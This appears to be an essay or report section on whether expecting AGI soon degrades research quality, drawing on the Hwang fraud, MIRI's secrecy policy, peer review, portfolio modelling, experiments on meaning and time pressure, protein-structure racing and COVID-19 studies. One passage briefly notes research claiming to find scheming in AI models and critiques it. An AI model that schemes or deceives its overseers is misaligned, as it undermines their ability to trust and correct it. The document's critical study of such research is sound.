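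### Whether high stakes excuse rough work

*Quality Matters Most When Stakes are Highest*, an essay by a researcher in AI safety, opens with the case of the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk. In 2004 he reported the first stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and a year later eleven more lines, matched to patients with diabetes, spinal injuries and other conditions. Investigators concluded that the first line came from an unfertilised egg that had begun dividing on its own. They found that the data for all eleven later lines came from two samples, neither matching the patients.

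The essayist, whose father has a spinal injury, thinks that Hwang was a capable scientist and that the first paper may have been an honest mistake. By 2005 Hwang had promised a paralysed singer on television that the singer would perform again, and he could not bring himself to admit that he couldn't yet make that happen. The essayist fears that safety researchers, who believe far more is at stake, will make smaller concessions of the same kind, such as accepting code from an AI without reading it or saying nothing about a suspicious test run because the model's release is near.

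Hwang's case is weak evidence about urgency because it is a single fraud, the essayist is guessing at the motive, and money and a possible Nobel Prize could also have motivated him. Still, the case makes it believable that other people's hopes can make a failure harder to report.

The best reply in the comments was that the example concerns honesty, which is separate from quality. This commenter expected much of the best safety work near AGI to be "extremely 'sloppy' by usual standards", because time and attention will be scarce and each extra hour on one safeguard will add less than the last. A lab would then do better to train, monitor and inspect a model imperfectly than to do only one of these superbly, as long as it is open about the flaws.

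Another commenter proposed a small model with the opposite result. Suppose quality grows with the logarithm of effort, so that extra effort adds less and less, but impact grows exponentially with quality. Then

impact = effort^*k*

where *k* measures how strongly impact depends on quality. If *k* is 2, ten units of effort on one project produce an impact of 100, while ten projects with one unit each produce 10 in total. If *k* is 0.5, the single project produces about 3.2 and the ten still produce 10. The commenter thought that *k* was above 1, because other researchers can build at once on a result that has passed many checks. Someone answered that ten papers are also ten chances of hitting on something important, and that people can then repeat the best one with care.

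Neither side measured *k*, and it probably varies with the work. Several safeguards around one model can each catch failures the others miss, which favours many rough efforts. This reasoning doesn't extend to a finding that other teams will treat as settled, because any error in it will carry over into their work. The earlier calculation about skipping checks led to a similar conclusion for mistakes that do more harm if AGI is near.

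Openness about flaws can also help opponents. Another comment cited Rowland and Molina, the chemists who first argued that CFC gases destroy the ozone layer. They found and published a complication that made the danger look smaller. Industry used it against them, but they gained respect from people who had assumed the chemists' minds were made up, and later evidence supported their original warning. The commenter admitted that nobody can know what would have happened if they had kept quiet.

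A more practical suggestion was for safety organisations to offer around $25,000 to anyone who finds a bug that changes an important result. Repeating other teams' studies should help too, though the essayist warned that replicators are often junior and reluctant to criticise established work. They may catch a coding error but miss a flaw in the whole method.

### Secrecy and holding back

Some safety researchers keep their findings private, or avoid a topic altogether, because they fear that their work will help others build AGI sooner. The best-documented case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit and one of the oldest organisations in the field. MIRI announced in its *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them.

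MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal, and it could not predict what its ideas would lead to. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors but does not make computers faster. Others might resemble probability theory, which was central to the invention of machine learning even though nobody needs it to run an image classifier. Publishing an idea of the second kind could speed up capabilities research years later.

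MIRI argued for secrecy partly on grounds of speed. It described itself as "in a hurry" and wanted to spend its time on research rather than on writing for outsiders. Its researchers also reported that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and that they thought more freely in private. With secrecy as the default, they could explore an idea first and consider publication later. MIRI expected a "significant net speed-up", but it also listed substantial drawbacks: less feedback from outsiders, less help to other researchers, more difficulty in hiring and raising money, and the trouble of keeping secrets.

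Short timelines weaken MIRI's argument that secrecy was needed to avoid advancing AI capabilities. MIRI reasoned that if existing methods were already close to AGI, its ideas would have little time to influence how others built it. But its staff disagreed about timelines, and it did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. Short timelines supported secrecy for a different reason, which was that secrecy saved time.

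The evidence that secrecy sped up research consisted of researchers' own impressions of closed retreats. Feeling free to think probably helps, but it doesn't show that the ideas were better, and secrecy removed the outside readers who might have judged them. MIRI's leaders later regarded their past alignment research as a failure. This is weak evidence against the secrecy policy, because the problem may have been too hard anyway.

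*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* attacks the idea of holding back alignment research for fear of speeding up AI. It quotes someone who had taken part in MIRI's secrecy and thought "we were overly cautious with infosec" (information security). The fear had been that a useful way of thinking would spread from MIRI to other safety researchers, and from them to OpenAI. In hindsight, this person saw too little evidence for that and wished they had shared more.

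The essay argues more broadly against "individual withdrawal", where people who worry about AI leave capabilities research, keep safety results to themselves or stay out of the industry. According to the essay, people who worry less take their places, safety researchers lose access to the best models and to each other's ideas, and governments hear fewer warnings from respected AI scientists, while AI arrives only slightly later. The essay doesn't estimate the delay, which is a large gap because its argument depends on the delay being too small to justify these losses.

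A reply defended secrecy in particular cases, such as when a researcher has an idea that anyone who builds AGI will eventually have to discover. If she says nothing, she doesn't hasten its discovery, and she can discuss her safety work on it freely once somebody else publishes it. The commenter decides case by case and finds this stressful, since he never learns whether he decided correctly, but he thinks it far better than a blanket rule. It does limit the damage of a wrong decision to one idea, when a wrong default can hide years of a whole organisation's research.

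### Skipping papers and peer review

People who expect AGI soon may also publish less because writing for journals and conferences seems too slow. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field that trains its own newcomers, finds its own funders and often publishes on its own forums. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told the magazine that someone who expects AGI within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Hobbhahn said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields.

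A three-month delay takes up an eighth of the remaining time for someone who expects AGI in two years, but only a fortieth for someone who expects it in ten. Waiting for peer review rarely keeps people from reading the work, though, because machine-learning researchers in all areas now post their papers online first. Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen the major papers on Twitter before the conference. The delay comes mainly from writing the paper, and some of that work is hard to separate from finding out whether the result is right.

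Impatience is only part of the explanation. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Only the last reason has much to do with urgency. Researchers at companies also face a commercial obstacle. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which most comments were about how a paper would look. The process discouraged people from starting projects that might never get clearance.

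Peer review of technical papers is difficult and unpaid, and so many reviewers now use ChatGPT to do it that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, has condemned the practice. Discussion on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, websites where many safety researchers post, is often faster and more detailed than a journal's. Review by friends is also efficient, because people who know each other's work don't need to explain the background.

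But friends tend to share assumptions. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods, which wastes the time they hoped to save by skipping the literature. Another group of researchers compared studies of scheming in AI to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which scientists hoping to find language read too much into the animals' behavior. They noted that a small, close-knit group of people who expect AGI soon had written most of the papers claiming to find scheming. Transformer's article rests on interviews and examples, so it cannot show that unreviewed safety papers contain more errors than reviewed ones. Researchers could test this by comparing how often the results of each kind replicate.

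A lab that wants both speed and criticism could post its results immediately and pay a sceptic from outside its circle to criticise them. This would take days or weeks instead of months, and would give the lab a reader who needs convincing, which it lacks when everyone there shares the same belief.

### When everyone plans for the same date

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who works on AI governance, thinks many of his colleagues are overconfident about short timelines, but he believes governments make a bigger mistake by hardly preparing for them. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) lists fourteen errors that Ord often sees, several of them in planning. People take a single year from a forecast and discard the uncertainty around it. They treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. They also choose the plan they would regret least, avoiding a long project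 even when it is the better bet because they would feel like a "chump" if AGI made it obsolete.

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from about three years to more than a hundred. He compares the situation to a town whose experts disagree about whether a nearby volcano will erupt within a year or in ten or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes early, and it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava if it comes later.

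An example shows what can go wrong when everyone relies on the same forecast. Suppose a short safety project yields 1 unit of value whenever AGI comes, while a long project yields 4 units, but only if AGI is more than three years away. If *p* is the chance that AGI comes within three years, the long project yields 4 × (1 − *p*) units on average, so the short project is the better choice when *p* is above 75%.

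| Chance of AGI within three years | Short project | Long project, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.8 |

If all the researchers in a field accept an estimate of 80%, they will abandon their long projects. If the true chance is 50%, they will then get 1 unit per project instead of an expected 2. In this example, sticking to long projects when the true chance is 80% loses much less, only 0.2 units per project.

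How likely early AGI must be before a short project is the better choice depends heavily on how much more good the long project would do. Ord thinks the risk of AI arriving early might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. If the long project would do ten times as much good, the short one is better only when the chance of early AGI is above 90%. Few researchers can say whether their own long project is worth four short ones or ten, and they discuss this ratio much less than when AGI will arrive.

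In practice, teams usually take the best ideas first, and later teams repeat some of the earlier work. The example so far has ignored this and counted the hundredth short project as being as useful as the first. Suppose instead that a hundred teams are divided between short and long work, and that the total value of each kind grows with the square root of the number of teams doing it. Short work yields 10 × √(number of teams), and long work yields 40 × √(number of teams) if AGI comes late. If all hundred teams do the same kind, the averages are the same as before, 1 unit per short project and 4 per long one.

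Suppose the 80% estimate is exactly right. If all 100 teams do short work, they produce 100 units. Moving one team to long work loses about 0.5 units, because the other 99 still do nearly all the same work, and gains 8 units on average, because nobody was doing long work before. Further moves increase the total until about 61 teams are doing short work and 39 are doing long work, which produces 128 units on average. Even if the estimate were 95%, about four of the 100 teams should be on long projects.

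The mix also limits the field's loss if its estimate is wrong. If the true chance is 50%, the best division would be 20 teams on short work and 80 on long, for an average of about 224 units. The 61 to 39 division, based on the wrong forecast, would still average about 203, compared with 100 if every team worked on short projects.

Ord recommends that researchers specialise, so each one need not divide their time. Those who are well placed to achieve something now should continue, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should not give it up because AGI might come first. The balance matters across the field as a whole, and a team can judge which kind of work is short of people only if it knows what other teams are doing. That is harder to find out when research organisations keep more of their work private.

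## Controlled experiments on mission, meaning and time pressure

Arguments about urgency mostly assume that people work differently when they think their work matters or that time is short. Economists and psychologists have tested both ideas by randomly assigning people to conditions, so that the keenest workers could not choose the most meaningful task. None of them tried to change participants' beliefs about AGI. Even METR, which evaluates AI models, varied only access to AI tools in its randomised trial with experienced programmers.

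### Telling people what their work is for

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for short paid tasks. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. They all did the same job, clicking on the centre of each of the 90 cells in a medical image. The first image paid 10 cents, and the rate fell by a cent per image until it reached 2 cents.

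The researchers thanked some of the workers and told them they were marking tumour cells for cancer researchers, who had more images than they could label. A comparison group received instructions only to mark "objects of interest". The remaining workers received the same instructions and a warning that nobody would keep their work.

Knowing the purpose led more people to start and to keep going. The share who labelled at least one image was 4.6 percentage points higher than in the comparison group (95% interval about 0.7 to 8.5). The share who labelled five or more was 8.5 points higher, at 45.6% compared with 37.1% (interval 3.8 to 13.2). When people who gave up are counted as zeros, those who knew the purpose labelled about 5.7 images each and the comparison group about 4.7.

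Accuracy hardly changed. The comparison group clicked within two pixels of the true centre for about 65% of cells, and knowing the purpose raised this by 0.7 points (interval −2.6 to 4.0). Averaging by worker shows a larger gain of 2.5 points, but gives someone who labelled one image as much weight as someone who labelled fifty. People who labelled more than ten images were about 14 points less accurate, and Chandler and Kapelner suspected that they were working too fast. If so, knowing the purpose could make each person slightly more careful but also keep people working longer, leaving average accuracy unchanged.

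The workers who expected their labels to be thrown away labeled about as many images as the comparison group, but their accuracy was 7.2 points lower (interval 3.1 to 11.3). They rated the task as no less meaningful, so their accuracy probably fell more because they expected nobody to check their work than because the work meant less to them. A lab that wants more careful work might therefore gain more by making sure that somebody uses and checks each result than by talking more about its mission.

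Other experiments also find that meaning increases effort. Armouti-Hansen, Cassar and colleagues, in *Efficiency Wages with Motivated Agents*, used a laboratory game in which an employer sets a wage and a worker chooses how much effort to give. Workers chose more effort when the job also benefited society. In the field experiment in *(Non-)monetary incentives and the meaning of work*, the effect of meaning added to that of pay but overlapped with that of recognition. Chandler and Kapelner thanked their workers as well as telling them the purpose of the work, so some of the extra output may have come from the thanks.

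### Working for a cause you support or oppose

The tumour study compared a good purpose with none, whereas Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, studied what happens when people work for a cause they dislike. They recruited 207 Middlebury College students during the 2012 US presidential election, having asked about their politics some weeks earlier, and randomly assigned each one to Barack Obama's campaign or Mitt Romney's. The students had 15 minutes to address envelopes and fill them with campaign letters to independent voters in Ohio.

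Students working for the candidate they preferred completed 15.6 letters on average, 72% more than the 9.1 completed by those working for the opponent (a difference of 6.5 letters, interval 4.9 to 8.2). Most of the difference came from refusals, because about a third of the students assigned to the opponent completed no letters. Among students who did some work, those working for their preferred candidate completed about 19% more.

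The 72% figure overstates what commitment adds, because it compares supporters with opponents. Carpenter and Gong's neutral group was the students who had offered the campaigns nothing in an earlier question about dividing $100 between themselves and a campaign. Supporters produced 27% more than this group, and opponents produced 43% less. These estimates are less secure than the 72% because the researchers could not assign indifference at random, but they suggest that working for the wrong mission reduces output more than working for the right one raises it.

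Carpenter and Gong also varied the pay. Everyone received $20, and some students received another 50 cents or a dollar for each letter.

| Average letters completed | $20 only | $20 plus a rate per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Working for the opposed candidate | 6.3 | 11.8 |
| Working for the preferred candidate | 14.7 | 16.6 |

Paying by the letter raised output by 86% among opponents and 13% among supporters. At an AI lab, the nearest equivalent to an opponent might be a capabilities researcher who thinks faster progress is dangerous. A high salary might make up for some of her reluctance, but unlike the students, she chose her employer and could ask to change teams.

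How strongly supporters felt made almost no difference to their output. Those who had offered money to their candidate completed 0.15 more letters than those who had offered none, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.4. Among opponents, those who had offered money to the other side completed about 2.8 fewer letters, although the interval just reaches zero. The supporters' result is relevant because feeling the AGI involves intensity as well as agreement. The study gives no sign that more intense agreement increases effort, but the supporters may already have been working as fast as they could, since stuffing envelopes for 15 minutes leaves little room to work harder.

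There is better evidence on people who are already committed. In two field experiments, *Political activists are not driven by instrumental motives* tested whether activists canvass because they expect to persuade voters or to help their own careers. The treatments targeted these two motives, and a check showed that they worked as intended, but the activists neither planned nor did any more canvassing than before. A replication gave the same result, and the study had enough participants that it probably didn't miss a large effect. It suggests that activists canvass mainly to express what they believe in. Similarly, lab staff who already think AGI is the most important thing in the world may not work much harder when a leader repeats it.

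### A purpose workshop in a multinational company

Most of these tasks took minutes, but in *Meaning at Work*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 3,000 white-collar employees of a consumer-goods multinational in 14 countries for two years. They invited a random half to a one-day workshop called "Discover Your Purpose", which the company already ran elsewhere. Participants spent two weeks reading and reflecting beforehand. At the workshop, they told a small group stories from their lives, wrote a one-line statement of their purpose and considered whether their job served it. About two-thirds of those invited took part.

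Managers at the company score each employee from 0 to 150 once a year, and a score below 80 is substandard. At the start, 10.4% of uninvited employees scored below 80. The invitation reduced the share scoring below 80 by 2.6 percentage points (interval 0.6 to 4.6).

A team's average can improve because people do better or because weak performers leave. To separate the two, Ashraf and colleagues repeated the analysis using each person's score from before the experiment. Those scores were fixed, so any change in the average had to come from changes in who was on the team. Departures accounted for 1.3 of the 2.6 points, and improvement among people who stayed accounted for the other half. This split is uncertain, because the interval for the departures part runs from about −0.7 to 3.3 points. The share of employees with outstanding scores did not clearly change.

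The invitation also raised the annual rate of leaving by 2.8 percentage points, from 13.2%. Departures among employees who were not invited did not catch up over the next 16 months, so the workshop seems to have prompted departures that would not otherwise have happened in that time. Many of the extra leavers probably had jobs that paid well but meant little to them. About two-thirds of the increase in bonuses came from the departure of low performers. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues reported a 4% rise in pay in a 2024 draft of the paper, but the 2025 version reports no clear change in total pay.

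In the same study, employees outside the experiment who chose to attend the workshop were 7 points less likely to leave within a year than those who did not. But the randomised estimate is that attending made people about 5 points more likely to leave. The 12-point difference comes from the kind of person who signs up. A lab that compared staff who attend its AGI retreats with staff who stay away could likewise conclude that retreats build loyalty, even if they were making people leave.

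Unlike a leader urging everyone to feel the AGI, the workshop let employees look for their own purpose without having to adopt the company's. Virginia Minni, one of the researchers, told Chicago Booth's *Purpose at Work Translates into Performance* that the approach is "bottom-up instead of top-down". A lab could copy it by asking researchers whether building AGI serves what they care about. Some would probably leave, and whether that helped the lab would depend on who they were. The multinational lost some of its weakest performers, but a lab might lose the people most worried about safety.

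### Deadlines, speed and errors

Time pressure has a clearer effect on quality than meaning does. *A Meta-Analysis Of The Effect Of Time Pressure On Human Performance* (Szalma, Hancock and Quinn, 2008) combined 827 results from 125 reports and found that time pressure makes people faster but less accurate at perceptual and thinking tasks, with a small harmful effect overall. The results differed widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to the effect in any particular job.

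In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) used a task that resembles part of a researcher's work. They asked 109 people, mostly final-year medical students, to answer 16 clinical questions from their own knowledge, then again with a search engine for medical papers. Participants had three, six or nine minutes to search for each answer, in a randomised order, and afterwards rated whether they had had enough time.

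| Time pressure the participants reported | Correct before searching | Correct after searching |
|---|---|---|
| High | 31% | 41% |
| Medium | 35% | 55% |
| Low | 36% | 65% |

Searching raised the share of correct answers by 29 percentage points when people felt little pressure and by only 10 when they felt a lot. Under high pressure, people were also more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Some of the gap probably reflects harder questions, because the researchers randomised the time limits but grouped the answers by how much pressure people reported, and a difficult question can make nine minutes feel short. People were also less confident in their rushed answers, which is mildly reassuring because a researcher who knows a result is shaky can say so.

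Deadlines can also change which options people try. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* (2022), Wu, Schulz and colleagues had 99 people play a game with four options that paid out different, unpredictable amounts. Players had to find the best option by trying them. In some rounds they had unlimited time, and in others they had 0.4 seconds for each choice. Under the time limit, the odds of repeating their last choice were about 40% higher (interval 22% to 58%). They also earned less and were less inclined to try options they were unsure about.

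This resembles threat rigidity theory's prediction that people under threat fall back on what they have practised most. However, the game is weak evidence about how a research director would choose between a familiar method and a new one, because 0.4 seconds is barely enough time to press a key, while a director with a month to decide has plenty of time to think about what she doesn't know.

Fear and haste may do more harm together than separately. Pursuit's *Stressed and rushed?* describes an experiment in which 42 people prepared a pitch for their dream job and delivered it to two stern "experts" in lab coats, who were really colleagues of the researchers. The stress had little or no effect on the quality of their decisions until the researchers added time pressure. The finding needs a larger replication. If it holds at labs, an alarming forecast would do the most damage to decisions in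 the weeks before a model's release.

### Deadlines, stress and original ideas

Much of AI research is thinking of things to try. *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance* (Said-Metwaly, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2019) combined 12 studies that gave people either a short or a long time limit for creative tasks. In most of the studies, people had to think of many answers to an open-ended question, such as how else a common object could be used. The longer limit raised the originality of their answers by 0.89 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 81st percentile of people with the shorter limit. It did not clearly change the number of answers or how many categories they covered.

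The true effect is probably smaller. Where a study had tested several time limits, the analysis used only the shortest and the longest. The reviewers rated seven of the 12 studies as weak and none as strong. Across all measures of creativity, the average effect was 0.55 in the American studies and 2.40 in the two from other countries. Tests showed signs of publication bias (the tendency for striking results to get published) in the overall result, but not in the originality scores.

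Said-Metwaly and colleagues also combined 38 studies in which experimenters explicitly asked people to be creative. The request raised creative performance by about 0.26 standard deviations, and it improved originality more when there was no time limit. A team leader's request for bold ideas may therefore achieve less under a tight deadline.

More recent work compares time pressure with other kinds of stress. Huang and Yu (2025), in *The double-edged sword of stress*, found that stress created by experimenters lowered creativity by 0.20 standard deviations on average. Physical stress and time pressure lowered it by 0.45, and adults suffered most from time pressure. Competition seemed to help adults. Being judged by others had little effect overall, though severe forms did harm. An earlier analysis of 76 experiments, summarised in *The Creative Brain Under Stress*, found that creativity fell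 when people felt unable to control the source of their stress.

This suggests that a race against a rival lab might help creativity as long as staff feel they can win, while the prospect of a disaster they feel powerless to prevent might harm it. This is only a plausible extension, because a stressor in a laboratory usually ends within about an hour, while a person who expects AGI to go badly can worry about it for years and may get used to it or become exhausted.

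Surveys of workplaces do not show the same harm. *The effect of time pressure on individual work outcomes* (Yuan, Wu and Xie, 2024) combined 44 samples with 14,694 people and found a correlation of only 0.03 between time pressure and innovation (interval −0.04 to 0.10). *The nonlinear effect of time pressure on innovation performance* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2023) found a J-shaped pattern in a similar body of work, with the best results at high pressure. Managers may give urgent projects to their most inventive people, which would hide a harmful effect. Employees with weeks to meet a deadline may also be able to drop less important tasks, which someone with three minutes for one question cannot do. The surveys can't show which explanation is right, but their results are a good reason not to apply the experimental figures directly to an AI lab's annual output.

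### How far the results apply to AI research

The experiments give fairly good evidence for one step in the argument, that people do more work, and are more willing to start it, when they think it serves a purpose they care about. This tells us about the pace of routine work, but there is almost no evidence here about the direction of research, because no participant chose a research question.

Even the effect on pace is likely to be smaller at a frontier lab. Chandler and Kapelner's comparison group did not know why they were clicking on dots, whereas an AI researcher already knows what her experiment is for. Extra effort may also add less to research output than it does to clicking, because a team whose training runs are limited by computing power could work 20% longer and finish the same number of runs.

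The time-pressure studies set limits of seconds or minutes on a single task, but a researcher who expects AGI in three years still has time to run almost any one experiment properly. Her forecast will lead to the errors seen in these studies only if she or her manager sets short deadlines because of it. The forecast could also give a particular project more time, if she cancels others to focus on it. The findings on haste therefore apply more directly to a lab with a fixed release date than to one whose staff merely expect AGI soon.

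The largest gap in the evidence is that whether dread or awe about AGI improves or worsens a researcher's judgement remains untested. The missions in these studies were helping cancer researchers, winning an election and living by one's own purpose, and none involved work that the workers thought might kill them. The stress studies did frighten people, but with tests, audiences and deadlines unrelated to the meaning of the task.

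Quality was also easy to score, because each cell had a known centre and each medical question had an agreed answer. A finding about whether a model is deceptive may take years to confirm or refute. Experimenters could avoid this problem by planting errors. They might show a random half of a group of AI researchers a demonstration of a powerful unreleased model, give the other half an equally long talk on a neutral subject, and then ask everyone to review a draft paper containing a serious mistake. If reviewers normally catch the mistake 50% of the time, the experiment would need about 385 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 40%. Planting several mistakes in each paper would reduce that number. The experimenters could then offer everyone an hour to spend either rerunning the paper's analysis or planning a new project, and see whether the people who had watched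 the demonstration were less willing to check the analysis.

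## Observational studies of urgent science and strong company cultures

Unlike people in a timed experiment, some scientists have believed for months or years that time was short. Structural biologists have feared that a rival was about to publish first, and in early 2020 doctors were treating COVID-19 without any proven drug. Other researchers have since measured the quality of the hurried work, but they could not assign urgency at random, so other factors could explain each result.

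### Racing to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They grow crystals of a protein, expose them to X-rays and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Most of the credit goes to whoever publishes a structure first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, asked whether this makes the most important structures worse. They studied 20,434 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of nearly all such work, and included only the first structure of each protein.

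In most fields it is hard to tell how important a project looked beforehand, or to separate its importance from how well the scientists carried it out. The archive let Hill and Stein do both. They measured a project's potential by predicting its citations using only facts that scientists knew before they started, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction is rough, accounting for about 18% of the variation in citations.

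They measured quality by combining three technical scores: how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the model fits the tenth of the data that the scientists had set aside, and how many of the protein's building blocks sit at implausible angles. The archive's software calculates or verifies these scores, so a team cannot inflate them.

Hill and Stein then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. About 6% of the low-potential projects were races, in which a second team had already submitted a nearly identical protein when the first team's structure came out. The share was 3.8 percentage points higher for high-potential projects. Scientists on these projects also took about two and a half months less to get from X-ray data to a finished structure, which usually takes 1.8 years. Their structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough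 to move an average structure down to about the 25th percentile. Lower quality matters in practice because drug designers need fairly detailed structures, and about 35% of those from ordinary laboratories missed a common threshold for resolution.

To test whether the quality gap arose because important proteins are harder to solve, Hill and Stein allowed for size, since larger proteins are harder. This reduced the gap by only about a tenth. They also compared projects led by the same person, in case careless scientists were choosing famous proteins. The gap shrank to about 0.5 standard deviations, but the same scientists still did worse work on their more promising projects.

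### What structural genomics groups did differently

The best evidence about motive comes from structural genomics groups, which governments funded to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins and share the results. These groups published papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had much less to gain from being first. If quality fell only because important proteins are harder to solve, it should have fallen just as steeply in both groups.

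Between low- and high-potential proteins, the quality of the structures fell by about 0.26 standard deviations in the genomics groups and about 0.65 among other scientists. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4 (interval 0.3 to 0.5), to competition. They think this may understate the effect, because the genomics groups may also have cared a little about being first. The genomics groups spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, while other scientists spent less time on them.

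The comparison is imperfect because genomics groups worked in larger teams and on simpler proteins. These differences cancel out if they affect all projects equally. But a well-equipped team might have its greatest advantage on difficult, important proteins, which would exaggerate the effect of competition.

The genomics groups were also much faster overall, taking 0.6 years on average to get from data to a submitted structure, compared with 1.7 years for other scientists. Most of this gap probably arises because the genomics groups rarely wrote papers. Their results still reached other scientists about a year sooner and were at least as good. Scientists in a race, by contrast, seem to have saved time by spending less of it on the structure itself.

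In an experiment, Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. The expected time to finish was 17 months among those told that a rival was very unlikely, and 11 months among those told that one was very likely. The second group planned only slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six. The drop was 5% to 10% for the most substantial checks, which were repeating key experiments and running extra ones. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed answered similarly. Only about 8% of those contacted replied, and they may not have wanted to admit that they would cut corners.

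### Repairing hurried work

Later teams made up about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing. When someone improved a structure, the first improvement came 3.1 years later on average and usually required a new crystal and a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. They get the top figure by counting every repeated structure as a repair, although some teams must have had other reasons to solve a protein again.

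Some hurried work is easier to repair than other work. Hill and Stein give the example of a naturalist who rushes out a survey of 350 bird species instead of 700. Somebody else can add the missing species without redoing the first 350. In AI research, a lab can add test questions to a hasty evaluation, but if it trained a model on flawed data, it may have to train the model again. Anyone who expects AGI within three years also has little reason to assume that others will repair her mistakes in time.

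Hill and Stein expect racing to lower quality in fields that meet three conditions: people agree on which projects are promising, finishing second carries a penalty, and extra time reliably improves the work. Much capabilities research meets all three. The penalty can be small. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams beaten to a protein structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though they received less attention. A company that is beaten to a model release could lose far more.

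But the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's study hurried because a rival might finish first, which is different from expecting AGI soon. The study's results give no reason to expect worse work from a safety researcher who thinks AGI is three years away but would be delighted if another team solved her problem tomorrow. The results apply better to a colleague who wants his own lab to announce the solution.

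### The first COVID-19 papers

Early in the pandemic, researchers had good reason to hurry even if they had no rivals. *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (Jung, Di Santo et al., 2021) matched 539 COVID-19 papers with papers on other subjects that used the same type of study and appeared in the same journals the year before. Journals took a median of 13 days to accept the COVID-19 papers and 110 days to accept the others. Jung and colleagues then scored the papers' methods with standard checklists.

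| Type of study | COVID-19 papers | Matched papers |
|---|---|---|
| Case series, which describe patients without a comparison group (out of 5) | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Cohort studies, which follow groups over time (out of 8) | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Case–control studies, which compare ill people with others (out of 8) | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Studies of diagnostic tests with a low risk of bias | 23% | 45% |

Haste did not cause all of this gap. One item on the checklists is whether the researchers followed patients for long enough, and nobody could have followed COVID-19 patients for a year by May 2020. Only 57% of the COVID-19 case series met this standard, compared with 97% of the matched ones. That item accounts for about 40% of the gap in case series and 30% of the gap in cohort studies. Other weaknesses are harder to excuse. For example, 58% of the COVID-19 case series fell short on how they selected patients,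 compared with 38% of the matched ones. The two sets of papers also came from different places, with 70% of the COVID-19 papers from Asia and Oceania, compared with 31% of the matched ones.

In *Following the science?*, Quinn, Burton and colleagues (2021) compared COVID-19 papers with others published in the same months of 2020 in four leading medical journals. They judged that 33% of the COVID-19 papers had a low risk of bias, against 73% of the others. Among observational studies alone, the figures were 32% and 61%, so the gap is not only due to there being fewer randomised trials of COVID-19. However, the researchers could see which papers were about COVID-19 and may have expected them to be worse.

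Quinn and colleagues also found that 7 of the 54 COVID-19 papers (13%) needed a retraction or a serious correction, while none of the other papers did (interval for the difference 6 to 24 percentage points). Part of this difference may be because thousands of people were reading the COVID-19 papers closely. At an AI lab, a hurried internal result with few readers could contain just as many errors and never be corrected.

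The main evidence on the other side comes from *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* (Smith, DeVito and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fixed their methods before analysing any data, then compared registered COVID-19 drug trials with drug trials from before the pandemic. The COVID-19 trials were more likely to have a comparison group and to assign patients at random. They were less likely to keep people unaware of who was getting which treatment, but this difference appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the trials. The researchers called their findings inconclusive, though the findings pointed towards better design in the COVID-19 trials.

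These studies can all be right because Smith and colleagues examined plans for trials, whereas nearly all the papers Jung reviewed were observational. A doctor with fifty patients' records could write a paper in a week, but a trial needed a protocol and approval first. Urgency may have led to many weak reports without making the design of trials any worse.

Even well-designed trials could be wasteful. Early reports on hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, rested on limited data, yet Jung and colleagues report that researchers had registered 230 COVID-19 trials of it by the end of June 2020. With only 50 patients each, these trials would together have enrolled more patients than the largest British trial had by then, but most would have been too small to give an answer.

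### Why the RECOVERY trial was fast and reliable

That British trial was RECOVERY, which tested several treatments on hospital patients. Its organisers began recruiting on 19 March 2020, nine days after they submitted the protocol (*Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*). By 8 June they had enrolled 11,303 patients in 176 hospitals (*Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*). On 16 June they announced that dexamethasone, a steroid, reduced deaths. It was the first drug to do so in a randomised trial of COVID-19 patients, according to Sirkis, Jones and Bowden (2022), in *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?* Among patients on ventilators, it cut deaths by about a third. On 5 June, the same investigators had announced that hydroxychloroquine did not work (*Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*).

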